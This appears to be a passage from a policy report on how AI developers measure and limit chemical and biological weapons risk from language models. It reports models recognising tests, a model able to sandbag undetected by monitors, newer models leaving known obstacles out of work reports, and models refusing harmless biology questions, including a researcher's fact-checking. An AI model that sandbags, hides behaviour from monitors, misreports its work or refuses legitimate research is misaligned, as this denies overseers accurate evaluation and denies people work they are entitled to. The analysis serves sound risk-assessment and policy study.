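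Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* reported the finding prominently. According to the article, the risk assessment looked largely at what models do without malicious human input. That is true of the report's chapter on AI sabotage, but in the tests behind the headline, the models complied with harmful requests.

By September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. In a broader set of tests, it cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. The company gave no separate result for chemical weapons, so it is unclear whether the weakness Anthropic found in February remains.

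### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic assesses known weapons separately from novel ones, because it expects different people to pursue them. The table shows its position in February 2026.

| | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Individuals and small groups with limited resources | Moderately resourced teams, including ones with expert backing |
| Possible harm | Catastrophic | Far beyond COVID-19 |
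| Could Claude Opus 4.6 help significantly? | Possibly, with high uncertainty | No, in the company's judgement |
| Main safeguards | Classifiers, vetting of exempt users, protection against theft of the model | Monitoring of the model's abilities |
| Risk rating | Very low but not negligible | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic gave the higher rating to the danger to which its model could not yet contribute much. This is understandable because the possible damage was greater and the company had no detailed account of how AI would contribute to it.

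The division worked badly for chemistry, though. A chemical weapon's harm is limited by the quantity delivered, so it could hardly do more damage than a pandemic. The February definition of novel weapons therefore covered hardly any chemical weapons, although it nominally included them. Anthropic also presented its evidence on known weapons as covering both chemistry and biology, but all five kinds of test in its table were biological.

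Anthropic has since changed the definition. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The current wording also requires only "potential for catastrophic harm", with no comparison to COVID-19. A novel chemical weapon can now meet the harm condition more easily, but a model has to provide more help to cross the threshold.

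### Testing chemists

No public laboratory trial appears to have tested whether language models help people with chemistry relevant to weapons. The evidence comes from studies done on paper. One large study of teams included chemical weapons among its subjects, and in June 2026 Anthropic described a small trial it had run that covered only novel chemical weapons.

In Anthropic's trial, ten chemists with PhDs worked independently, seven with Claude Mythos 5 and three with only the internet. Anthropic calls the chemists non-experts, presumably because they had no background in weapons. Most ratings of the model's help were close to moderate, and participants thought it had made up for expertise they lacked. The plans were plausible on paper but depended on untested physics, and the model could not solve the problems of scale.

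Anthropic says that the model gave "significant uplift" over the internet-only group, but it published no scores. The groups had seven and three people, so there are 21 ways to pair someone who used the model with someone who had only the internet. On a standard two-sided rank test, the difference would be statistically significant only if the internet-only person did better in at most one of those pairs. Anthropic may have had such a result, or it may have meant only that the difference was large.

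In September, three chemistry experts tried Mythos 5.1 and rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it the equivalent of 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. Their average rating was 2, equal to the biology experts' median, but their own median was 3. Three ratings are too few to settle whether the model's help with chemistry equals or exceeds its help with biology. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, observes that most of Anthropic's decision about novel weapons depends on exercises of this kind.

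The ratings may not be on the same scale. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview earlier in the year, it asked biologists to consider events much worse than COVID-19, and chemists to consider events worse than the deadliest terrorist attacks, with more than 3,000 casualties. (The company must mean deaths, since Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack injured more people than that.) Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 killed at least seven million people, over 2,000 times the chemical threshold. A model could therefore score higher in chemistry for helping with a much smaller disaster.

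Records of actual misuse do not show whether the chemical danger matches the biological one. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers seven kinds of harm, including biological misuse and conventional weapons, but has no category for chemical weapons. Few users may have sought help with them, or the company may have looked less hard for such requests. The categories also overlap, because two of the report's five biological cases concerned venoms and toxins, and the Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxins too.

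Tests with human participants have gone further in biology than in chemistry. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 AI systems in several fields, including chemistry, but one of its most striking results with human participants concerns viruses. Non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with the help of models as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

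Nobody can safely apply the biological results to chemistry, because they could understate or overstate the danger. If chemists can work from a recipe, good written advice should help them more than it helped the novices who tried to grow cells and assemble DNA. But if adequate recipes are already available, a model may add little, and the remaining obstacles would be materials, quantity and delivery. Researchers could test this by having beginners attempt harmless syntheses in a supervised teaching laboratory, some with a model, some with a correct written procedure and some with only the internet. The results would also test Danzig's claim about recipes, which so far depends mainly on the history of one sect.

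## Can the risk be measured while the models keep changing?

Each test of a language model covers one version, used in one way. To estimate the risk from the result, an assessor also has to know whether the test revealed everything the model could do, and whether the model people use today behaves like the one tested.

### Why a low score proves little

A language model's parameters are billions of numbers, and developers cannot tell from them what the model has learned about chemistry or biology. Researchers can link some patterns inside a model to particular ideas, but they cannot list everything it can do, so they have to give it tasks and observe the results.

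SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of OpenAI's newest flagship model, which had the same underlying model but different safeguards. When SecureBio sent one set of dangerous requests to an early variant without the outer classifiers, it refused only 2.1% of them. Earlier OpenAI models had refused them all under the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the set.

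Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. Testers can raise a score with clearer instructions, better tools or more attempts. Refusals also make scores harder to interpret, because they don't show whether the model could have answered. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 36 of the other 60 correctly. Its score is 36% if refusals count as wrong, 60% if testers leave them out, and 76% if they count as right.

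SecureBio leaves refusals out of its scoring, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test this way. In its own biology tests, OpenAI has counted refusals as successes to get an upper limit on what a model might know. Both methods are defensible, but under OpenAI's, a new model that refuses more often gets a higher score even if it knows no more biology than its predecessor.

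Test results also depend on how a request is worded. Some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English, and wording could affect biology tests in a similar way. OpenAI asked two leading pandemic scientists to draw dangerous ideas out of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards removed. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that they had to use short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. They found the model weak at combining known biology into new threats. A specialist asking precise questions might have drawn out more dangerous ideas.

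A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found signs of this in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, when the model reasoned at length, according to the news site Forkast. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing OpenAI's own summary, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than its predecessor. Testers often look for these signs in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, so they can miss cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't mention it there.

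Recognising a test would matter most if the model then did worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without the company's monitors detecting it. Testers had pushed the model to evade detection, so this is not evidence that Astra held back on its biology tests, but OpenAI might not have noticed if it had. Mowshowitz raises that worry about GPT-6.2, whose scores fell slightly on some biology tests, but he admits that it comes more from a general concern about sandbagging than from the scores.

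A high score is better evidence that a model has a dangerous ability than a low score is that it lacks one. A model without the relevant knowledge cannot easily score well unless the answers were in its training text, but a model with the knowledge can score badly for many reasons. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and models without the ability always fail the test. If models with the ability fail only 10% of the time, a failed test lowers the chance that this one has it to about 9% (0.05 ÷ 0.55). If poor elicitation makes capable models fail half the time, a failed test lowers the chance only to 33% (0.25 ÷ 0.75).

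### Why an old result may not fit today's model

The most obvious change to a model is a new version. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that within a year Claude went from doing worse than leading experts on the Virology Capabilities Test to comfortably beating them. A higher version number is still a poor guide to any particular ability. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on that test, but SecureBio found that it did worse on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised knowledge.

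Developers can also add tools. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which gave a model from the same family as o3 a web browser, a terminal for running code, and links to users' files. OpenAI decided to treat it as High capability in biology and chemistry, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*. In April OpenAI had said only that its models were approaching that level. The model was also new, so the tools may not explain the whole difference, but OpenAI named terminal access as one of the new risks.

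Further training can make a model safer or more dangerous. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, describes a pre-release model that helped non-experts write better plans for radiological attacks. Its developers trained it further to address the kinds of help the study had identified and updated the content filter. When they repeated the test, the model no longer crossed the framework's threshold. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to be more dangerous, without the developer repeating the test on the modified version.

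Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can pass abilities from one model to another. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, releasing six smaller open-weight models trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with its large model R1. Other developers distill models without the owner's permission, and OpenAI strengthened its protections against this for GPT-6.2, according to Mowshowitz. A safety assessment of the original model does not cover the distilled one, which may gain much of the original's skill without its refusals.

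The tests change as well. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores in its older system cards with those in its latest ones, because it keeps revising its policies, questions and grading. When it reports figures for an earlier model, they may come from an updated version of that model rather than the one it first released. A chart that seems to show steady progress may therefore combine scores that measure different things.

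Careful trials cannot keep up with the pace of model releases. SecureBio had 18 days from receiving access to GPT-6.2 Astra to delivering its final report, and OpenAI released the model four days later. The laboratory work alone in the Active Site trial took eight weeks. Luca Righetti, writing for METR, counted four new frontier models released while the trial ran.

Righetti thinks companies can accept this delay if they can reverse their decision. If a trial shows that a closed model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. That reasoning fails for an open-weight model because nobody can recall the copies, so the evidence would have to exist before the release.

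### What "cannot rule out" meant for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide how strongly to protect Claude Opus 4. It started from a threat model in which people with a basic scientific or technical education used Claude to help develop a weapon, most worryingly a biological one.

Anthropic then looked at benchmarks. These had been reassuring while models knew less than experts, because a model that answered questions poorly would also give poor advice. Once Claude was beating virologists on questions in their own specialties, the benchmark no longer supported that argument. But the high scores did not prove that Claude could guide someone through a project, which is very different from answering questions.

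So the company turned to its planning trial, which compared people using Claude without its safeguards to people using only the internet. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists an uplift of 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4, which were released at the same time. With eight to ten people in each group, chance could account for much of the gap.

There was even less evidence from the laboratory. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people and found no sign that Claude helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people believed, though the tasks were basic.

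None of this showed that Opus 4 had reached Anthropic's threshold, which was the ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical background. But Anthropic said that it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model could do so. As a precaution, it applied a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3, to Opus 4 but not to Sonnet 4.

The phrase describes a gap in the evidence. Anthropic could call earlier models safe because they had failed tests that a dangerous model would probably have passed. Opus 4 did too well for Anthropic to make the same argument, and the large laboratory trial that might have shown real danger did not yet exist. Anthropic also admitted that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk and about whether anyone could estimate it meaningfully.

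The policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no decisions about whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. This fits the evidence better, because models' abilities grow gradually. It also makes the company harder to hold to account, because anyone can check whether a measured result is above a published number, while an overall judgement is much harder to contradict.

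### What OpenAI tested in GPT-6.2

OpenAI still classifies its models by capability thresholds. Under the framework it published in April 2025, a model counts as High in biology and chemistry if it could give novices meaningful help creating known threats. It counts as Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a separate set of tests for each level.

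OpenAI had treated its leading products as High since ChatGPT agent, so the open question was whether GPT-6.2 had reached Critical. Several of the newer tests that Turner describes are relevant to that question. One, Bio-Probe, used 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model could not have read the answers. The model received a description of each experiment and a hypothesis, and estimated the probability that the result would support the hypothesis. In another test, the model had to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and each method was graded separately for how new it was and how well it worked.

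The company Sequitur Research tested how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra could do by itself. In a simulation, the model had to modify three harmless organisms, a task that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. It had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance once it had started. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for a worrying result in this test.

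OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, as High in biology and chemistry, but not as Critical. Mowshowitz, who follows such assessments closely, saw a small net gain on the tests for Critical. He doubts that the models belong in that category, but he is not confident about it.

That seems a fair reading of the evidence, which is broad but weak. On a test with only 21 results, a model that got 14 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 45% to 83%. The simulated laboratory included only what its programmers had thought to simulate, and without a threshold, OpenAI would not have known what to do even if a model had scored very well there. None of these new tests had a person use the model in a real laboratory.

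### A rule written before the results

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework* tries to limit this kind of discretion by fixing the rule in advance. Its participants, most of whom had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject, wrote attack plans under three conditions. One group planned without the model for a day, then revised their plans with it on another day. A second group never used the model, and a third had it from the start. Experts who did not know which plans had involved the model then scored all the plans for accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

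The model gives what the framework calls material uplift if, on at least one of these measures,

adjusted *p* < 0.05, and

average with the model − average without it ≥ 0.10 × the range of the scale.

The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. With 20 measures and no real effect, about one would fall below 0.05 by chance, so the researchers apply a correction that makes each test stricter as the number of measures grows. The other condition screens out differences too small to matter. For example, the average on a scale from 0 to 100% must rise by at least 10 percentage points. A measure must meet both conditions for plans written from scratch with the model, and again for plans revised with it.

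Only the radiological plans exceeded this threshold. Yet experts rated the model's instruction as equal to a specialist's or better in 69% of the chemical cases and 19% of the biological ones. Evidently, a model can give expert-level instruction even when its users' plans are not much better than those of people with a search engine.

The rule has its own weaknesses. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement on the second day may be partly due to the extra four hours. The framework also leaves out trained people on the grounds that they could manage without AI, but the analysts most worried about specialists dispute this.

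A more serious problem is that a ten-point rise is the wrong test for a rare disaster. Scientists estimated an average 2.6% chance that a biological plan written with the model would cause mass casualties. Even if the chance without the model had been zero, the rise would have been only 2.6 points. To count as material uplift on that measure, the plans would have had to be several times more likely to work. Other measures, such as accuracy, could still have shown an effect.

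A separate check assesses whether the plans would work reliably, and the result depends on which experts' ratings are used. Specialists in terrorist operations put the chance of mass casualties from the same biological plans at 19.6%, more than seven times the scientists' figure. The limit was 4%, and the plans stayed under it only because the framework uses the lower of the two ratings. That choice makes sense, because a weapon that does not work will fail however well the attack is organised.

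### The number of attempts

A threshold is about the model, while the risk also depends on how many people try to use it for harm. In its simplest form,

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that each succeeds × harm per success.

The figures in the table are invented, apart from the uplift of 1.42, which is the pooled estimate from the Active Site trial. That trial measured performance on harmless laboratory tasks, so applying its result to a whole attack is also a guess.

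| Invented case | Attempts per year | Chance of success for each | Expected successes per year | Chance of at least one success in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10% |
| Uplift of 1.42 | 10 | 0.142% | 0.014 | 13% |
| Uplift of 1.42 and ten times as many attempts | 100 | 0.142% | 0.14 | 76% |

Doubling either uplift or the number of attempts doubles the estimate, but the number of attempts contributes more uncertainty because so little is known about it. The trial's range for uplift was 0.74 to 2.62, a factor of about three and a half. No trial measures how many people will try to make a weapon, and two sensible analysts' estimates of that number could easily differ by a factor of ten.

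Data on past plots narrow the range only a little. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* cites a database of known plots in which someone apparently meant to release a chemical or biological agent. Of 387 chemical plots, 11 (about 3%) caused at least 100 casualties. Of 89 biological plots, 23 led to the use of an agent, and none caused that many casualties.

None of the 89 recorded plots caused 100 casualties, but that record is consistent with any chance of success per plot from almost zero to about 3%, some 30 times the figure in the table. If each plot had a chance *p* of causing that many casualties, the chance that all 89 would fail is (1 − *p*)⁸⁹, which is still 5% when *p* is about 3.3%. The record also includes only plots that were discovered.

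Language models might encourage some would-be attackers and deter others who believe that AI companies read their conversations. Even a company that measured uplift perfectly would not know which effect is larger.

### The argument over precaution

People who want safeguards before there is proof of danger point out that protecting a harmless model wastes money and annoys some scientists, while failing to protect a dangerous one may contribute to an epidemic. Suppose safeguards cost $50 million a year and the epidemic would do $1 trillion of damage. The safeguards would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of the epidemic by just one in 20,000.

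In his METR article, Righetti thinks the classifiers AI companies now use probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that waited for a trial to show danger would have to choose between delaying its product and releasing it with rushed safeguards. He recommends that companies build safeguards early and think in advance about which trial results should lead them to use those safeguards fully.

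A sceptic can answer that this reasoning would justify almost anything. Nobody can rule out that a university course or a library will help an attacker, and if the imagined loss is large enough, the same calculation would justify restricting either. "Cannot rule out" describes a limit of the tests, and all tests have limits. The conclusion in the example depends on whether the safeguards lower the chance by one in 20,000, and being unable to rule out harm doesn't help establish that.

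Measuring the risk is expensive, and precautions against attackers can also slow down the people studying how to do it. Stephen Turner, who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, tried to use AI agents to check the facts in his own review of biosecurity tests. Nearly every model he tried refused at some point because the subject looked dangerous, and he ended up checking the facts by hand, as he recounts in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026).

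The sceptic is right about the phrase, but the objection is weaker against what Anthropic did in 2025. The company was concerned about a particular kind of attacker, and a trial had pointed towards danger. The protections covered a narrow class of requests, and the company could loosen them later. A ban on releasing the model would have needed much better evidence. Still, a company that restricts a model because it cannot rule out harm should say what result would persuade it to lift the restriction, since otherwise uncertainty can only lead to more restrictions. A rule like the one in the Amazon study has faults, but it can give a negative result.

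### What secrecy costs

AI companies know a good deal about their models but much less about how many people want to misuse them. Anthropic acknowledges that governments know more about what threat actors plan and intend. Intelligence services may therefore be able to narrow the estimate of the number of would-be misusers, the most uncertain number in the calculation, but they seldom publish what they know.

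Companies also withhold details. OpenAI released only a general verdict from the two pandemic scientists, for the good reason that specific findings could draw attention to harmful ideas. But readers have to accept that the model was weak without knowing what the scientists asked or how close the model came to something dangerous.

Secrecy also makes it hard to correct an overestimate or underestimate of the risk. If serious attempts are rarer than companies assume, the public is putting up with precautions it does not need, and sceptics cannot prove it. If attempts are becoming more common, companies may find out too late. The American and British institutes that test models before release can combine some of the two kinds of knowledge, but outsiders see little of the result. Governments could at least say whether they know of a handful of serious attempts a year or dozens, which would improve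 public estimates without revealing how they found out.

### What this means for a commander

Elicitation is meant to bring out a model's best performance, which is what a company worried about misuse by skilled users needs to measure. The resulting scores will usually overstate how well the model would serve a military user. An officer reading a model's summary of a suspected chemical attack needs to know how badly the model can fail when someone tired types a hurried question.

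A new version of a model causes a staff the same trouble as a new supplier, because its faults may be different. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. That is a serious fault in a headquarters, and a planning officer who had come to trust the older model's reports would not learn of it from the newer model's benchmark scores.

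Test awareness is a problem for armed forces because exercises are tests. A model may recognise an exercise from invented place names and neatly staged reports, and it may behave differently in a war. Organisers could use records of real incidents instead, but if those are public, the model's training data may include them and their outcomes.

Some routine precautions would help. A headquarters can keep the same model version for the length of an operation and run the same set of staged reports through every new version before it goes into service. Before acting on an important answer, an officer can ask the question again in different words. If the answers differ, someone should check the original reports. Even if they match, the model may have made the same mistake twice, so an irreversible decision needs a check that does not depend on the model.

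## Do safeguards and legal controls change the outcome?

AI companies have added safeguards to their models, although no one has yet measured the danger well. How much the safeguards help depends on the attacker, because a control that stops a beginner at home may barely slow a government laboratory. The table gives a rough judgement of the main controls.

| Control | Novice | Trained specialist | State programme | Cost to legitimate science |
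|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Often stops | Sometimes delays | Little effect | Models refuse harmless questions |
| Account checks and trusted access | Usually stops | Stops those without a credible institution | Weak if the institution looks civilian | Paperwork, and exclusion of some scientists |
| Filtering of training data | Removes some help | Little effect | Little effect | The model knows less, whoever is asking |
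| Synthesis screening | Often stops | Hinders | Little effect | Delays and expense |
| Control of chemical precursors | Limits quantity | Limits quantity | Slows imports | Licences and record-keeping |
| Deterrence and public health defence | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | May prevent an attack | Money that could go to other research |

### Refusals and classifiers

*Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, argues that a model's abilities set the upper limit of the threat. Within that limit, the threat depends mostly on which requests the model fulfils and for whom, and developers can test and improve this behaviour between releases. A pilot benchmark from the group Tech Against Terrorism compares closed and open-weight models on this behaviour, and the article calls the results poor.

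Determined users can sometimes get past refusals and classifiers, and even a refusal that holds applies to only one model. Gounder reports that when Claude refused to help the virology group, one of Anthropic's five cases, the group sent its request to a different model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic did not say whether that model answered. A classifier therefore protects the public best when the model it guards can do something that models with weaker safeguards cannot.

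Safeguards hinder biologists who ask harmless questions. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) proposes a way to weigh this burden against the protection safeguards provide. "Uplift" here means a change in benchmark results when someone adds a safeguard, not a change in what people can do.

Mahato keeps four measurements apart: how many ordinary biology questions the system answers correctly, how many legitimate questions it blocks, how well it tells risky questions from harmless ones, and how many correct answers it gives to questions about hazardous knowledge. He does not combine them into one score. One set-up beats another only if it is no worse on all four and better on at least one. To measure how well a system tells questions apart, he pairs risky questions with harmless ones on similar subjects and calculates

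selectivity = share of risky questions blocked − share of harmless questions blocked.

A system that refuses everything therefore scores zero, as does one that refuses nothing.

His main experiment tested two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with each of three added safeguards, making six set-ups. To pass, a set-up had to be selective and block no more than 20% of routine biology tasks, after an allowance for chance. Two set-ups passed, both using Opus.

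The added safeguards did not improve the results. Opus alone refused all 47 risky questions and 21 of the 47 harmless ones, so its selectivity, the refusal rate for risky questions minus the rate for harmless ones, was 55.3 percentage points. One added safeguard changed nothing, and the other blocked two more harmless questions, which lowered selectivity by 4.3 points. Because no risky question reached the added safeguards, the experiment could not show whether they would have caught one. An auditor who saw only the final refusals could wrongly credit the added safeguards for them.

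Mahato then took the two passing set-ups to 104 new pairs of questions.

| Set-up | Harmless questions blocked | Risky questions blocked | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus's own refusals | 31 of 104 | 92 of 104 | 58.7 points |
| With an AI moderator added | 42 of 104 | 92 of 104 | 48.1 points |
| With a simple wording filter added | 31 of 104 | 95 of 104 | 61.5 points |

The AI moderator blocked 11 additional harmless questions but no additional risky ones. The wording filter blocked three additional risky questions and no additional harmless ones. Both set-ups failed because they blocked far more than 20% of the harmless questions.

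How often safeguards interrupt a biologist's work depends on the subject. A plant geneticist might never see a refusal, while a virologist might see several a day. Opus with the wording filter blocked none of the routine laboratory tasks that Mahato held back for testing. On a set of legitimate questions chosen to detect needless refusals, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none.

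The number of innocent people affected also depends on how rare attackers are. If one in 10,000 sensitive questions came from an attacker, and Claude refused questions at the rates in the table, it would refuse about 3,400 harmless questions for every attacker's question it refused. That could still be worth it if the one refusal prevented an epidemic, but many scientists would have harmless questions refused.

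Mahato also tested whether other AI models could judge how much dangerous information remained in an edited answer. The models had to recognise whether an edit had added or removed such information, and they were right between 36% and 59% of the time, below the 90% he had required. Researchers can count refusals fairly easily, but they can't yet rely on an AI model to confirm that a partly censored answer is safe.

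The safeguards Mahato added were diagnostic examples, not the classifiers that AI companies use in their products, and he did not measure whether they reduced biological risk. His figures are good evidence of the downsides of refusals but almost no evidence of how many attacks refusals prevent.

### Trusted access and filtered training data

Under trusted access, a company gives the most sensitive functions only to people whose identity and institution it has checked, which would spare many scientists these refusals. Anthropic has started to divide its users this way. In August 2026 it announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs, but Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that the company does not offer protein design to general users of its most capable model.

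A novice would find it hard to pass a check of identity and workplace, but a specialist might pass easily because the check doesn't establish what they intend. The influenza researcher in Anthropic's cases worked at a credible institution. Still, a scientist with a career to lose may hesitate to leave a record under their own name, and a company can withdraw access from a named person more easily than from an anonymous account.

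A state can give its weapons scientists civilian job titles, as the Soviet Union did, so checks on institutions are least effective against the people with the most resources. These checks also shut out honest scientists in countries that American companies do not serve, and small laboratories may struggle with the paperwork.

Filtering removes dangerous material from the training text, so nobody has to judge each user's intentions. It also protects open-weight models, which classifiers on a company's servers cannot protect. But it removes knowledge that vaccine researchers also want. A developer could train one filtered model for the public and another for checked users, at extra expense. Specialists would lose little from a filtered model because they already know much of what the developer removed.

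Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who studies open-weight models, estimates in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025) that carefully selecting training data makes a model roughly ten times as resistant to tampering. He adds that this resistance is still limited.

Biological design tools have fewer protections than language models. The Frontier Model Forum says that trained refusals and automatic monitoring are common for language models but so far only theoretical for design tools, partly because it is hard to define a dangerous output. A request for a weapon is easier to recognise than a potentially harmful protein sequence. Data filtering is becoming more common for design tools, and for now their makers' main safeguards are controlling the data and who gets access.

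### DNA orders and chemical supplies

Makers of custom DNA can check both the customer and the sequence ordered. This synthesis screening works the same way whether the customer used a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook, which is a major advantage over any safeguard an AI company can apply.

Most screening compares the order with a list of known dangerous sequences. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, argued in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that fixed lists will fail once people can easily design new organisms. It said such design was well beyond the AI of the time but might be closer than it seemed. The Stanford team's new bacterial viruses give the warning some support. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), researchers found that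 AI-designed sequences could expose a weakness in screening software, then patched it.

Checks on customers matter more as lists become less reliable. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) also recommends that suppliers look at records of how a customer produced a design. Those records would help suppliers assess a sequence nobody has seen before, but a drug company may not want to show a supplier how it designed its next product.

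The same article recommends better enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment. These controls matter most for chemical weapons, because limiting the quantity of a chemical also limits the damage. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to control trade in listed precursors, and the Australia Group, an informal group of governments, coordinates export rules for many more. Industry uses some of these chemicals in huge amounts, so officials cannot simply ban them.

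Legal controls can also lapse. In July 2023 the US Congress let the government's main security programme for high-risk chemical facilities expire. Loosening the rules on chemicals could leave a country less safe overall, even if it tightens the rules on chatbots.

### Deterrence and public health

Controls on access do little against a government that already has laboratories, supplies and specialists. A government can be persuaded that an attack would not be worth it, though. In simple terms, an attack looks worthwhile to its leaders if

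*s* × *G* > *a* × *L*,

where *s* is the chance that the attack achieves its aim, *G* is what they would gain, *a* is the chance that others identify them and *L* is what they would then lose.

With invented values of 10 for *G* and 50 for *L*, an attack with a 50% chance of success and a 5% chance of exposure looks worthwhile, because the expected gain of 5 exceeds the expected loss of 2.5. If better vaccines and earlier detection cut the chance of success to 30%, and better forensic work doubled the chance of exposure to 10%, the expected gain would fall to 3 and the expected loss would rise to 5, so the attack would no longer look worthwhile.

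In *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues build a strategy for the United States on this idea. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense treats AI as part of the defence as well as part of the threat. In *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), it calls on the government to fund AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis, treatments and tracing an outbreak to its source.

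The argument assumes leaders who weigh gains and losses. A sect that wants to end the world would not be deterred, so defences would help only by stopping the disease from spreading. If vaccines, masks and isolation bring the average number of people each case infects below one, an outbreak dies out whoever started it. The same preparations help against natural disease, so they are the easiest of these measures to justify to sceptics, though they may alarm a rival.

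### The dispute over open-weight models

Safeguards on a closed model lose much of their value once people can download an equally capable model. Casper said in November 2025 that open-weight models were only "a few months behind" closed ones. In late 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, still trail the best closed models by some months.

The gap between closed and open models fluctuates. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper from the Centre for Future Generations, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI announced a closed model and DeepSeek a comparable open one. OpenAI and Anthropic pulled well ahead within months, but DeepSeek nearly caught up again after updating its model.

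People who want to restrict open releases argue mainly that nobody can undo them, so a trial that finds a large uplift after release comes too late. Waiting six months, for example, means six months without the model's benefits, but the developer can still release it afterwards. Casper found about 7,000 openly shared models that people had altered to remove their safeguards. He did not say how many were capable enough to help with weapons work, and many surely were not.

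Supporters of open models reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, which is small if an equally capable open-weight model is already available. Reflection made roughly this comparison when it tested Beam against Kimi K3. Scientists also gain a great deal from open weights. A hospital can run a model without sending patients' records to a company, a researcher can examine its inner workings, and a laboratory can keep using the same version for years, which makes its results easier to repeat. Scientists in countries where closed models are unavailable may have no good alternative.

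Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a large change. If ten successive releases each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10%, none of them looks important, but together they multiply it by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰). Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as internet access without a language model, would avoid this.

On its own, the irreversibility argument would also count against publishing any scientific paper, since published papers can't be recalled either. A company also achieves little by withholding a model if a competitor releases a similar one the next month.

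The marginal-risk argument is convincing for a model that only matches what people can already download. It is much weaker for the first open-weight model with a new dangerous ability, because no earlier release exists to compare it with and a mistaken release could not be undone. *Beyond the Binary* proposes several tiers of release instead of a choice between fully open and fully closed, which would allow stricter tests for such a model.

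Some of the disagreement is about dangers other than chemical and biological weapons. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* weighs the harms and benefits of releasing models with weapons-relevant abilities. Its author worries most that very powerful AI systems will escape human control and says that this concern largely determines the conclusion. Two people who agree on the biological risk could still disagree about releases if they differ on whether open models reduce or increase the danger of losing control.

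Classifiers on closed models mostly delay novices' access to dangerous abilities. If a dangerous ability reaches open-weight models eight months after it appears in closed ones, classifiers can keep it from many people for about that long. The delay is much more valuable if governments use it to improve DNA screening and disease surveillance.

### What the law requires

The European Union and California impose the rules on American AI companies that matter most for weapons risks. Both leave much of the detail to the companies.

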